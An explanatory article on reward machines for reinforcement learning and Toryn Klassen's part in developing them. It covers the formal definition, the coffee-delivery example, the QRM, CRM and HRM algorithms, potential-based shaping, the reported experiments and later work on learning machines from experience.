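# Toryn Klassen's work on reward machines for specifying tasks in reinforcement learning

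## What a reward machine is, and Klassen's part in developing it

A reward machine is a finite state machine that specifies what a reinforcement learning agent is rewarded for. It takes in high-level events in the environment, such as "the agent is at the office", and outputs the reward or reward function for each step. Rodrigo Toro Icarte, Toryn Klassen, Richard Valenzano and Sheila McIlraith introduced the idea in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Valenzano was at the company Element AI, and the others were at the University of Toronto. They thought an agent might learn from less experience if it could inspect the specification of its task.

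### Reinforcement learning in brief

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error. At each time step, the environment is in some state *s*, the agent takes an action *a*, the environment moves to a new state *s′*, and the agent receives a numerical reward *r*. The standard model of this loop, the Markov decision process, assumes that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, and that the reward depends only on *s*, *a* and *s′*, regardless of what happened earlier.

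A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for a policy that maximises its expected total reward, with a discount factor γ (above 0 and at most 1) that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the total.

The Q-value q(*s*, *a*) is the discounted total that the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and follows its policy from then on. An agent that knew the Q-values of an optimal policy could act optimally by always picking the action with the highest one. Q-learning, a classic algorithm, estimates those values from experience. After every step it makes this correction:

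q(*s*, *a*) ← q(*s*, *a*) + α · [ *r* + γ · max q(*s′*, *a′*) − q(*s*, *a*) ]

The maximum is taken over the actions *a′* available in the new state. The bracket contains the difference between the old estimate and a new one, which is based on the reward just received and the best value available in the next state. The learning rate α sets how much of that difference the algorithm closes in each update. If *s′* ends the episode, the term for future value drops out. For example, if stepping onto a final square is worth 1, the estimate for that step starts at 0, and α is 0.5, then the first visit raises the estimate to 0.5 and the second raises it to 0.75. The squares leading there then gain value in turn.

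Q-learning converges to an optimal policy if the estimates are stored in a table with one entry per state and action, and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. It is also off-policy, which means it can learn about one policy from experience gathered while following another.

### Why show the agent its reward function

Reinforcement learning normally assumes that the agent knows neither how the world responds to its actions nor where the rewards are. In *Reward Machines*, a research article published in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research (JAIR) in 2022, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) accept the first assumption but dispute the second, because somebody has to write a program that computes the rewards, even for a robot in the real world. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) made the same point in *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL*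 with the example of a household robot, which gets no reward from the dirty socks it picks up. Programmers usually give the agent the reward program as a black box, so it can query the reward for its current situation but cannot see the stages and concepts the programmer had in mind.

Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019), in *LTL and Beyond*, give two reasons why such a program can be hard to write. The state may consist of raw pixels, so the programmer has no terms for things like wood or a factory. The rewarded behaviour may also take several steps, such as opening a freezer door, taking something out and closing the door, while a standard reward function covers only one step. In a reward machine, the events provide the missing terms, and the machine's states keep track of what has already happened.

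The argument for showing the agent its reward function is strongest when a person writes that function as code. If the reward comes from demonstrations, or from people comparing pairs of behaviours, there may be no readable program to show.

### The definition

The JAIR article defines a reward machine over a set of events. Formally each event is a propositional symbol, something that is either true or false at a given step. The machine itself has five parts:

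- *U*, a finite set of machine states, which are distinct from the states of the environment.
- *u*₀, the machine state in which every episode starts.
- *F*, a finite set of terminal states outside *U*. Reaching one of them ends the task, and a designer who wants a task without an end leaves *F* empty.
- δᵤ, the state-transition function. It takes the current machine state and the set of events that are true now, and gives the next machine state.
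- δᵣ, the state-reward function. It assigns to each machine state in *U* a reward function, meaning a rule that turns any step (*s*, *a*, *s′*) into a number.

The labelling function *L* connects the machine to the environment. It takes a step (*s*, *a*, *s′*) and returns the set of events that are true after it. Suppose the machine is in state *u* and the agent's action *a* moves the environment from *s* to *s′*. The machine then moves to *u′* = δᵤ(*u*, *L*(*s*, *a*, *s′*)), and the agent receives the reward that δᵣ(*u*) assigns to the step. This assumes that *L* detects events correctly, which Toro Icarte and colleagues concede is unrealistic in many real-world problems.

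In most of their examples, Klassen and his coauthors use a simpler variant in which the machine outputs a number that depends only on the machine state and the current events. The general form is useful when the reward also depends on details of the step itself. For a simulated running robot, for instance, they wanted a small penalty at every step for applying large forces to the joints.

In the original 2018 definition, Toro Icarte and colleagues attached reward functions to the transitions between machine states and did not include terminal states.

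### Delivering coffee

The running example is an office laid out as a grid. The agent moves one square at a time north, south, east or west. It picks up coffee by stepping on a coffee square, delivers it by stepping on the office square, and breaks any decoration it steps on. The task is to bring coffee to the office without breaking a decoration. Two machine states and an ending are enough for this task. In *u*₀ the agent still needs coffee, and in *u*₁ it has some.

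| Machine state | Events at this step | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u*₀ | no coffee, no decoration | *u*₀ | 0 |
| *u*₀ | coffee, no decoration | *u*₁ | 0 |
| *u*₀ | decoration | terminal | 0 |
| *u*₁ | no office, no decoration | *u*₁ | 0 |
| *u*₁ | office, no decoration | terminal | 1 |
| *u*₁ | decoration | terminal | 0 |

In a successful run, the machine starts in *u*₀ and the agent crosses some empty squares. The labelling function returns an empty set each time, so the machine stays in *u*₀ and the reward is 0. If the agent passes through the office before reaching coffee, the event "office" is true, but the machine still stays in *u*₀ and the reward is still 0. When the agent reaches a coffee square, the machine moves to *u*₁, again with no reward. After crossing more empty squares, the agent steps into the office, the machine moves to a terminal state, and the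 agent receives a reward of 1.

A failed run can match a successful one until the last leg. The agent collects the coffee, the machine moves to *u*₁, and the agent then steps on a decoration while cutting a corner. The episode ends with a reward of 0, since fetching the coffee earns nothing by itself.

When the agent enters the office from the square next to it, it receives a reward of 1 if it has coffee and 0 if it doesn't. The action and the positions before and after it are the same in both cases, so no function of grid positions and actions can give the right reward. This reward is non-Markovian, meaning that it depends on what happened earlier, which violates the assumption behind Q-learning. A policy based only on position also works poorly, because it has to treat every visit to a square alike. On a corridor square between the coffee and the office, the agent should head for the coffee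 on the way out and for the office on the way back.

The remedy is to let the agent base its decisions on the pair (*s*, *u*) of environment state and machine state, the product state. Walking into the office from (next to the office, *u*₀) always pays 0, and from (next to the office, *u*₁) it always pays 1. The reward is Markovian again. The chances of moving between product states follow directly from those of the environment:

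p′((*s′*, *u′*) | (*s*, *u*), *a*) = p(*s′* | *s*, *a*) if *u′* = δᵤ(*u*, *L*(*s*, *a*, *s′*)), and 0 otherwise.

The environment changes as before, and the machine state changes according to the events. A machine that has reached a terminal state stays there. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that any policy achieves the same expected discounted return in this enlarged decision process as in the original environment with the reward machine attached. An ordinary algorithm can therefore learn the task by storing values q(*s*, *u*, *a*) instead of q(*s*, *a*). This requires a larger table, so a grid of 100 squares with two machine states has 200 product states.

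A programmer could do this much by hand, by adding a "has coffee" flag to the environment's state, but the flag would not give the agent the table of transitions above. With that table, the agent can work out after any step what would have happened if the machine had been in another state, and the QRM and CRM algorithms make use of this ability.

### From temporal logic to reward machines

Fahiem Bacchus, Craig Boutilier and Adam Grove used temporal logic in 1996 to specify rewards for an agent's behaviour over time. By 2018, a popular approach was to translate a logical formula into a finite state machine, reward the agent when the machine reached an accepting state, and learn over pairs of environment and machine states.

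Before using reward machines, the Toronto group wrote tasks in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about order in time. Toro Icarte and colleagues presented this approach at the agents conference AAMAS in 2018. In their grid world, modelled on the game Minecraft, the task of making a rope was written as "eventually get grass, and then eventually use the toolshed". The agent receives a reward of 1 when the events of the episode first satisfy the formula, and 0 at every other step.

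Their method, LPOPL (LTL Progression for Off-Policy Learning), relies on progression, a rule that rewrites a formula after each step so that only the unfinished part remains. Once the agent has the grass, for example, the rope task becomes "eventually use the toolshed". LPOPL first applies progression to all the given tasks to find every subtask that could be left over. Given the two tasks "eventually *b*, then eventually *c*" and "eventually *d*, then eventually *c*", it finds one shared remainder, "eventually *c*", and so learns three sets of Q-values. During an episode, the agent chooses actions using the Q-values for what remains of its current task. After every step, LPOPL updates all three sets from the same experience, which off-policy learning permits, so the agent also learns about the second task while working on the first.

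QRM, the algorithm in the 2018 reward machine paper, generalises this scheme by using the machine state where LPOPL uses the leftover formula. The LTL approach gives reward only for completing a task, whereas a reward machine can also give different rewards for different behaviours, or keep giving reward for as long as a robot continues its patrol.

### Klassen's place in the papers

Klassen did his doctorate at the University of Toronto from 2015 to 2021, under McIlraith and Hector Levesque. As of May 2026, his homepage listed him as a postdoctoral fellow in the university's computer science department, working with McIlraith. His profile at the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto, also lists a fellowship in AI safety from CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation.

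The table below lists the main papers in this line of work, leaving out workshop versions and a 2020 software demonstration. Years and author positions come largely from Klassen's page in DBLP, a computer science bibliography, and the descriptions draw on his own annotated list. The last entry, *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025), came out of a collaboration with Utrecht University and appears to be his newest paper on the subject.

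| Year | Where | Subject | Klassen's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | AAMAS | tasks in temporal logic; LPOPL | second of four |
| 2018 | ICML | reward machines; QRM | second of four |
| 2019 | IJCAI | translating formal languages into reward machines | third of five |
| 2019 | NeurIPS | learning a reward machine from experience | third of six |
| 2022 | JAIR | revised definition; CRM, a simpler variant of QRM | second of four |
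| 2023 | *Artificial Intelligence* | expanded study of learned reward machines | second of six |
| 2024 | NeurIPS | reward machines under uncertainty about events | third of six |
| July 2025 | preprint | giving agents tasks through a formal language | second of five |
| August 2025 | preprint | reward machines with a stack as extra memory | second of six |

Toro Icarte is first author of five of the nine papers, and Klassen of none, but author order is a weak guide to who contributed what. For example, Klassen was listed third on *Learning Reward Machines* when it first circulated (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021), and second when the journal published it.

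The papers give little more information about who did what. The acknowledgements in the ICML and JAIR papers thank funders and institutions without describing each author's contribution, and the IJCAI paper only marks Camacho and Toro Icarte as contact authors. The JAIR article won the 2023 IJCAI-JAIR Best Paper Prize, which McIlraith received alongside her three co-authors, according to University of Toronto's *Sheila McIlraith awarded 2023 IJCAI-JAIR Best Paper Prize*. But Toro Icarte's doctoral thesis, "Reward Machines", earned an honourable mention at the planning conference ICAPS that same year, and the citation, reprinted in University of Toronto's *Two PhD alumni honoured with dissertation awards at ICAPS 2023*, credits the thesis with introducing the notion. Klassen's own thesis is instead about how to model an agent's changing beliefs about a dynamic world.

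The record is consistent with Toro Icarte leading the project and Klassen collaborating regularly from the LTL paper onwards, but it does not show which definitions, proofs or experiments were Klassen's.

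## How an agent learns faster by reading its reward machine

The simplest way to learn from a reward machine is ordinary Q-learning over product states. After each step, the agent updates only q(*s*, *u*, *a*), its estimate for the environment state *s* and machine state *u* it was in and the action *a* it took. In the JAIR article, Toro Icarte and colleagues use this method as the baseline for their own. It converges to an optimal policy under the usual conditions, but it makes little use of the machine. An agent that enters the office without coffee learns only that this step earned no reward. From the transition table, it could also have worked out that the same step with coffee would have completed the task.

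### Replaying each step from every machine state

Counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM) adds that missing inference. After each action it does the following:

1. The environment moves from *s* to *s′*, and the labelling function returns the events that are now true.
2. For every machine state *ū* in *U*, CRM looks up the machine state that would have come next, *ū′* = δᵤ(*ū*, *L*(*s*, *a*, *s′*)), and the reward *r̄* that δᵣ(*ū*) assigns to the step.
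3. It makes one Q-learning correction for each *ū*:

   q(*s*, *ū*, *a*) ← q(*s*, *ū*, *a*) + α · [ *r̄* + γ · max q(*s′*, *ū′*, *a′*) − q(*s*, *ū*, *a*) ]

If *ū′* is terminal, there is no term for future value.
4. The real machine moves to its own next state, and the agent continues from there.

In the coffee task, with α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and all estimates at 0, an agent without coffee stands just west of the office and steps east into it. The real machine stays in *u*₀ and the reward is 0, so the estimate for this step in *u*₀ becomes 0 + 0.5 · [0 + 0.9 · 0 − 0] = 0. CRM then replays the step from *u*₁, as if the agent already held the coffee. In *u*₁, the event "office" ends the task with a reward of 1, so the estimate for the step there becomes 0 + 0.5 · [1 − 0] = 0.5. The episode continues because the real machine is still in *u*₀.

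If the agent, still without coffee, later steps onto that western square from the one before it, the replay from *u*₁ gives 0 + 0.5 · [0 + 0.9 · 0.5 − 0] = 0.225. By the time the agent first finds coffee, it may already have positive values along a path to the office. Under the baseline, all of those entries would still be 0.

Only the machine state in a replayed step is hypothetical. The environment goes from *s* to *s′* with probability p(*s′* | *s*, *a*) whatever state the machine is in, so a replayed step is as good a sample as a real one. Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan's 1992 convergence proof for Q-learning therefore applies directly to CRM with a table of Q-values, which converges to an optimal policy under the same conditions as Q-learning.

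This argument fails when the past changes how the environment behaves in ways that *s* does not record. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated patient whose symptoms start to recede only after the agent has visited certain gene sites in the right order. A step observed before that change does not show what would have happened after it, so the method allows replays only between automaton states that share the same dynamics. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) gives a more everyday example. Once an agent has collected a box, entering its square no longer triggers the event "box collected". Replaying that step from a machine state in which the box has not been collected would teach the agent that the square is empty. This paper's method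 therefore replays only from machine states that the agent can still reach. QRM has a related bias under partial observability, where the agent does not see the full state.

### QRM, the 2018 form

Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), the algorithm in the ICML paper, makes the same corrections but stores a separate Q-function for each machine state. When the Q-values are kept in tables, this only changes how the same entries are arranged, so the two algorithms behave identically. The convergence proof in the 2018 supplement shows that each QRM update is a Q-learning update on the product states.

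Like LPOPL before it, QRM learns several tasks at once from the same steps, so an agent that passes the office while on patrol also gets better at deliveries. Toro Icarte and colleagues give an example with three office tasks whose reward machines have 4, 4 and 5 states under the 2018 definition, so QRM learns 13 Q-functions, one per state.

The difference between QRM and CRM matters once neural networks replace the tables, because QRM then needs a network for each machine state, while CRM uses a single network that takes the machine state as an extra input. CRM adds the replayed steps to the store of past experience from which the network trains. In one simulated world the two performed about equally well, although CRM needed a much larger network (three layers of 1,024 units, against six layers of 64 for each QRM network). CRM's main advantage is that it is easy to add to other off-policy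 algorithms. Toro Icarte and colleagues saw no clear way to combine QRM with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a standard algorithm for continuous actions such as joint forces. Neither method keeps its guarantee of an optimal policy with neural networks.

### One sub-policy per transition

Hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM) splits the task into pieces. It learns one sub-policy, or "option", for each pair of connected machine states, and a high-level policy that chooses which option to run next. When the task is to bring both coffee and mail to the office, there are nine options. Five move the machine to a new state, for instance by fetching coffee before the mail, and four keep it in the same state. In their experiments, Klassen and coauthors dropped the options that keep the machine in the same state and those that end in a broken decoration.

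An option receives the machine's reward, plus a bonus when the machine reaches the intended state. It can also receive a penalty when the machine reaches a different one. The gridworld experiments set the bonus to 1 and the penalty to 0. The high-level policy learns from the machine's rewards alone. Like CRM, HRM uses every step to update all the options.

These bonuses give HRM steady reward early on, but they also make it short-sighted. Suppose one coffee machine is three steps from the agent and twelve from the office, while another is five steps from the agent and six from the office. The route through the first machine takes 15 steps, and the route through the second takes 11. The option for fetching coffee still learns to go to the nearer machine, because it earns its bonus sooner there and then ends. The high-level policy cannot correct this, since both machines cause the same transition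 and it has only one "fetch coffee" option to choose. HRM can therefore settle on a worse route even with tabular learning and unlimited experience.

### Shaping the reward

Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards to a task whose real reward comes only at the end. If these are poorly chosen, they can change which policy is best. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that adding γ · Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward never changes which policy is best, where the potential Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state.

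Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the potential from the reward machine. They treat the machine as a small decision process in which the agent can make any event happen at will, and work out the value of each machine state. With γ = 0.9, holding coffee is worth 1, because the agent could deliver it on the next step. Having no coffee is worth 0.9, and the end of the task is worth 0. The potential is the negative of these values: −0.9 at the start, −1 with coffee, and 0 at the end.

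| What happens at this step | Machine's reward | Shaping bonus |
|---|---|---|
| no coffee yet, nothing happens | 0 | 0.09 |
| agent picks up coffee | 0 | 0 |
| agent has coffee, nothing happens | 0 | 0.10 |
| agent delivers coffee | 1 | 1.0 |
| agent breaks a decoration, no coffee | 0 | 0.9 |
| agent breaks a decoration, has coffee | 0 | 1.0 |

The agent gets slightly more reward for idling with coffee than without, which is meant to encourage it to fetch coffee. The bonus of 0.9 or 1.0 for breaking a decoration does not change the ranking of policies, even though it looks like a serious mistake, because every run from the start collects the same discounted total in bonuses. In that total, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, which leaves only −Φ(*u*₀) = 0.9.

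An agent that breaks a decoration on its first step gets 0.9. One that idles forever gets 0.09 + 0.081 + 0.0729 and so on, which also adds up to 0.9. An agent that picks up coffee on the first step and breaks a decoration on the second gets 0 + 0.9 · 1.0 = 0.9. A successful delivery adds its own discounted reward to this 0.9, so the best policy stays the best.

The proof establishes which policy is best, but not how quickly an agent finds it. In the JAIR experiments, shaping helped both CRM and the baseline in gridworlds but made HRM worse there, and the authors could not determine why. When agents had to learn ten tasks in a world with continuous positions, shaping made every method worse. *RECREG* (2026), a study of learning under safety constraints, tried similar shaping in another gridworld. Its own model-free method became slightly less stable and settled on a suboptimal policy, while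 a second learner ended up choosing the safest available behaviour, which earned no reward.

The same warning applies to a different change to the reward. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) gave agents in a maze with an invisible path a small penalty for each step off the path. The penalty did not change the best policy, which never leaves the path, but the success rates of five kinds of network with memory fell from 14–20% to zero.

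### The experiments of 2018 and 2022

The ICML paper tested QRM in three simulated worlds. The four office tasks were delivering coffee, delivering mail, delivering both, and patrolling four locations, all without breaking a decoration. A Minecraft-like grid had ten crafting tasks, such as collecting iron and wood in either order and then using the factory to make a bridge. In the "water world", the agent had to steer a ball to touch other moving balls in a prescribed order of colours, which meant dealing with continuous positions and speeds.

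Toro Icarte and colleagues compared QRM with Q-learning over product states and with two hierarchical methods. One hierarchical method had an option for each event, and the other used the reward machine to discard options that could not lead to reward. They ran 30 trials in the office, and three on each of ten random maps in the Minecraft-like world. In the office, QRM soon solved every task optimally. The hierarchical methods converged to worse policies, and Q-learning had not found an optimal policy after 50,000 steps. QRM also performed best in the Minecraft-like world and, with neural networks, on ten water world maps.

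The scoring exaggerated some of these gaps. The 2018 paper measured discounted reward, which shrinks with every extra step. The authors later pointed out that a policy that takes 104 steps instead of 100 scores only 0.66 on that measure when γ = 0.9. The JAIR article switched to average reward per step, on which the same policy scores 0.96. It also added single-task experiments, because the 2018 experiments were all multitask, which had led some readers to think that QRM worked only for multiple tasks.

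In the new office experiment, Toro Icarte and colleagues ran each method 60 times on the four tasks together. CRM quickly learned to solve them all optimally and did far better than the baseline. HRM learned faster at first but levelled off below the optimum. A further 60 runs on the hardest task alone, delivering both coffee and mail, gave the same ranking with a smaller gap between CRM and the baseline. The gap was much larger in the Minecraft-like world, where rewards are rarer.

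The last experiments used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints, and averaged 20 runs per method. In the first task, the robot ran back and forth between two points for 1,000 steps, earning a reward of 1,000 per lap and a small penalty for using force. By the end of training, CRM completed about 9 laps and HRM about 6. HRM's robot ran at full speed to each turning point and overshot it, while CRM's slowed down beforehand so it could turn quickly.

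Klassen and his co-authors designed the second task to favour HRM. The robot had to run past four markers to a fifth, and only the fifth gave a reward. HRM reached it in under 90 steps. CRM reached it in 120 steps in some runs but was unreliable. CRM's replaying helps when a step that brings no reward in the current machine state would have brought one in another. In the lap task, a robot that happens on one turning point while looking for the other gains useful experience. In the second task, only the last machine state can give a reward, so a robot that has never reached the fifth marker has no rewarded step to replay.

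In all of these experiments, people wrote the reward machines by hand and the event detectors made no errors. The gridworlds were also small enough to calculate the optimal policy. These conditions are good for comparing learning methods, because every method works from the same correct specification. But the experiments don't measure how much of the advantage would remain if the machine or detector were faulty, or how well the methods would work on a task whose relevant events nobody has listed.

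### The cost in computing time

CRM makes one correction per machine state at every step, and HRM makes one per transition. With several tasks, both do this for every task's machine. The table gives the average running times that Toro Icarte and colleagues reported for runs without reward shaping.

| World | Setting | Baseline | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office (seconds) | one task | 2.5 | 11.9 | 16.1 |
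| Office (seconds) | four tasks | 2.9 | 32.1 | 38.6 |
| Minecraft-like (minutes) | one task | 0.9 | 6.3 | 8.8 |
| Minecraft-like (minutes) | ten tasks | 1.3 | 49.2 | 62.4 |
| Water world (hours) | one task | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Water world (hours) | ten tasks | 3.1 | 23.4 | 37.1 |
| HalfCheetah (hours) | laps | 7.7 | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| HalfCheetah (hours) | fifth marker | 7.1 | 7.4 | 5.7 |

The learning curves in both papers count steps in the environment, so they do not show this extra computing. On a physical robot, where each step takes time and causes wear, the extra computing is worthwhile because it reduces the number of steps needed. In a fast simulator, the choice is less obvious. During the 49 minutes that CRM needed for the ten crafting tasks, the baseline could have taken about 38 times as many steps. The corrections within a step do not depend on one another, so computing them in parallel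 narrows the difference.

For some tasks, more training steps would not have helped the baseline. Plain DDPG trained on the lap task for 30 million steps, which took more than three days of computing, and still did no better than random behaviour.

### CRM and QRM against newer methods

Replaying has also worked well with more elaborate machines. *About Time* (2025) added clocks to reward machines and replayed steps with different clock readings and delays, which raised returns significantly in two small test worlds. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) tested Q-learning with replays on a machine that can count, and Q-learning learned faster than the newer method the paper proposes, on problem sizes that both could handle. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) compared QRM with a generic form of memory, a neural network that received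 the last 100 states as input, and only QRM reached the best possible score.

Tasks with many parts in no fixed order are harder for CRM. An ordinary reward machine needs a state for every set of parts already finished, so *N* parts require about 2 to the power *N* states, and CRM replays each step from all of them. Levina and colleagues propose QCoRM, which learns a policy for each part and separately learns what order to do the parts in. QCoRM avoids HRM's short-sightedness by adjusting the reward for each part according to the length of the whole episode.

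They compared QCoRM with CRM, HRM and other methods in four worlds, with ten runs each. When the agent had to collect boxes, HRM was the fastest with two boxes but failed with eight. QCoRM and CRM solved both versions, and QCoRM did so sooner. CRM needed a compressed reward machine for eight boxes, because the ordinary one ran out of memory beyond five. On HalfCheetah, CRM initially learned faster than QCoRM with three positions to reach, but only QCoRM managed four. CRM's running time grew exponentially with the number of parts, while QCoRM's grew linearly.

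A second line of work keeps the reward machine but replaces Q-learning with model-based learning. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*, Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025) have the agent estimate how the environment responds to each action, share those estimates across all machine states, and plan with them. The JAIR article had suggested that reward machines might be useful for this kind of learning. On an office map with walls and decorations, QR-MaxRM, the version with full access to the reward machine, matched the optimal policy after 3,125 steps on average, compared with 225,140 for QRM.

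On a larger map, the comparison was 5,630 steps against about 9.9 million for QRM. That map had a nearby coffee machine worth 1 and a distant one worth 1,000, and QRM kept returning to the nearby one. Most of this difference probably comes from exploration. R-Max, an older model-based algorithm that seeks out untried actions but shares nothing between machine states, needed 82,000 steps.

Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, found the same limitation with a simulated car that had to visit places in a car park. CRM still worked well as the sequences became more complicated, but it helped little when the goal was hard to find, because the agent has to come across a rewarding step before CRM can spread what it learned about that reward across the machine's states. Olivieri and colleagues combined CRM with hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed attempt as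 if the place where the agent ended up had been its goal. Across 20 runs per method, only agents trained with the combination learned to solve the hardest parking task.

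## Learning the machine from experience, and coping with unreliable event detection

In the work described so far, a person writes the reward machine to specify a task. In a 2019 NeurIPS paper and its 2023 journal extension, Toro Icarte and colleagues describe an agent that instead builds a reward machine from its own experience and uses the machine's state as memory. The agent needs memory because it sees only part of the environment's state, a condition called partial observability. A person still chooses the events and supplies the labelling function, but the agent has to find out which events are worth tracking.

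### Three machines for the same reward

The paper's running example is the cookie domain, in which a hallway connects an orange, a green and a blue room. The agent sees only the room it is in. Pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear at random in the green or the blue room, and eating the cookie earns a reward of 1. The agent can then press the button again. If it presses the button before eating the cookie, that cookie disappears and a new one appears at random. The events are the agent's current room, a cookie in that room, pressing the button and eating a cookie.

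Suppose the agent has pressed the button, found the blue room empty and returned to the hallway. It should now go to the green room. But the hallway looks exactly as it did before the button press, when the right move was to go to the orange room.

Toro Icarte and colleagues compare three reward machines for this problem. All of them give 1 for eating a cookie and 0 otherwise.

| Number of states | What the states distinguish | Use as memory |
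|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | none |
| 3 | press the button next; try the blue room next; try the green room next | enough for an optimal policy |
| 4 | no cookie; cookie in green or blue; cookie in green; cookie in blue | enough for the best possible predictions |

The three-state machine has no state for "cookie in blue", because an agent that always tries the blue room first will eat any cookie it finds there.

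Several other groups were developing ways to learn reward machines at about the same time, using logic solvers, program synthesis or inductive logic programming (which learns logical rules from examples). They worked on fully observable problems and looked for the smallest machine that reproduces the rewards. In the cookie domain, the smallest such machine has only one state and is useless. Searching for the machine whose best policy earns the most reward would find the three-state machine, but would require computing an optimal policy for every candidate. Toro Icarte and colleagues thought this would take too much computation, so they looked for machines that predict well instead.

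### Perfect reward machines

They call a reward machine perfect if its state, together with the current observation and action, predicts the next observation and reward as well as the full history does. Formally, for every history that any policy could produce,

Pr(*o*ₜ₊₁, *r*ₜ | *o*₀, *a*₀, …, *o*ₜ, *a*ₜ) = Pr(*o*ₜ₊₁, *r*ₜ | *o*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *a*ₜ),

where *o* stands for observations, *a* for actions, *r* for rewards, and *x*ₜ is the machine state at step *t*. The four-state cookie machine meets this condition.

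The paper proves two theorems about such machines. The first concerns belief states, which give the probability of each possible environment state given everything the agent has seen and done. If the agent can reach only finitely many belief states, a perfect reward machine exists, because the machine can have one state for each of them. With a noisy sensor, each reading shifts the probabilities a little, so the agent may pass through infinitely many belief states. The theorem doesn't guarantee a perfect machine in that case.

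According to the second theorem, if the machine is perfect, any policy that is optimal over pairs of observation and machine state is also optimal for the original problem. An agent with a perfect machine can therefore use ordinary reinforcement learning and ignore the rest of its history.

The first proof uses a separate event for every combination of action and observation, far more events than a designer would normally list. With a short, hand-picked list, a perfect machine may not exist.

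### Searching for a machine

Checking the definition directly would require a model that predicts observations, which might be images. Toro Icarte and colleagues check something cheaper. They call the set of events that are true after a step a high-level observation, or "label" for short, and ask how well the machine narrows down the next label. The agent records a number of episodes, and the search looks for the machine that minimises

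Σᵢ Σₜ log |*N*(*x*ᵢₜ, σᵢₜ)|.

Here *i* runs over the recorded episodes and *t* over their steps, and σᵢₜ and *x*ᵢₜ are the label and machine state at that step. *N*(*u*, σ) is the set of all labels that came next in the data when the machine was in state *u* and the current label was σ, and the vertical bars denote the size of this set. The designer sets a maximum number of machine states, since a large enough machine could memorise the recorded episodes.

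In the cookie domain, an agent leaving the hallway may next see the orange room, or the green or blue room with or without a cookie. The one-state machine has to allow all five labels, so each such step adds a penalty of log 5, or about 1.61. When the four-state machine is in the state "cookie in green", only three labels can follow: the orange room, the green room with a cookie, and the blue room without one. The penalty is then log 3, or about 1.10.

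With unlimited data from an agent that keeps trying every action, any perfect machine within the size limit reaches the minimum, but an imperfect machine may reach it too. In the paper's example, an invisible force drags the agent downwards, so moving up usually fails until the agent presses a button that switches the force off. A perfect machine needs separate states for "force on" and "force off". But the button changes only how likely the agent is to reach the cookie, not which labels are possible, so a machine can reach the minimum without the second state. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) presents a later approach to partial observability that also infers a second kind of machine.

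Toro Icarte and colleagues compared four search methods. Mixed integer linear programming and constraint programming are exact methods, which find the best machine given enough time. Local search starts from a random machine, changes one transition at a time as long as the total falls, and starts again when it gets stuck. Tabu search keeps changing the machine instead of restarting, and avoids the machines it visited most recently.

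They tested these methods on 120 problems from three simulated worlds, with a limit of ten minutes each. Each row of the table covers 30 problems and shows how often each method found the best machine of the four. Ties count for every method involved.

| Steps of experience | Integer programming | Constraint programming | Local search | Tabu search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 29 | 10 | 10 |
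| 10,000 | 8 | 21 | 18 | 8 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 6 | 27 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 4 | 30 | 8 |
| All | 38 | 60 | 85 | 28 |

The exact methods ran on sophisticated commercial solvers, while the local search was a simple Python program. Local search still did clearly better on the larger problems, which matter most for an agent that keeps gathering data. The 2019 paper had used only tabu search, and switching to local search improved the agents' performance considerably.

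### Learning to act with a learned machine

The agent first acts at random for 200,000 steps and searches for a machine that fits what it saw. It then learns a policy over pairs of observation and machine state. If it encounters a label ruled out by the machine, it adds the episode to its data and searches again. When it finds a better machine, it relearns its policy from scratch.

QRM's experience replay needs a correction in this setting, because a step that is likely in one machine state may be impossible in another. For example, an agent that enters the green room and sees a cookie should not replay that step from "no cookie". Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore replay a step from a machine state only if the resulting label is in *N* for that state, which rules out replaying this step from "no cookie" or "cookie in blue".

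This only partly fixes the problem, because the rule still allows a replay from "cookie in green or blue", where the agent should find a cookie in the green room only half the time. If most of the replayed steps come from visits when the cookie was already known to be in the green room, the agent will overestimate its chance of finding one there. The rule also fails in the example of the invisible force, because the same labels are possible whether the force is on or off.

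The learning experiments used the cookie domain and two other tasks with the same layout of three rooms and a hallway. In the symbol domain, a sign in one room shows which symbol the agent should visit elsewhere, and a wrong choice brings a penalty of 1. In the 2-keys domain, the agent has to open two doors with different keys to reach coffee, and it can carry only one key at a time. Every move has a 5% chance of failing.

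One version of the method trained a standard deep Q-network, DDQN, with the machine state as an extra input, and the other used QRM with neural networks. The comparison methods were DDQN given the last ten observations, and three other deep learning algorithms, A3C, ACER and PPO, with recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one step to the next. All four comparison methods also received the labelling function's output.

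The agents with learned machines reached an optimal policy in the cookie domain and came close to one in the symbol domain. In the 2-keys domain, the QRM version learned considerably better policies than the DDQN version. QRM also generally learned faster, but it was less stable with machines found by tabu search. The comparison methods did better than random behaviour but made little progress on any task.

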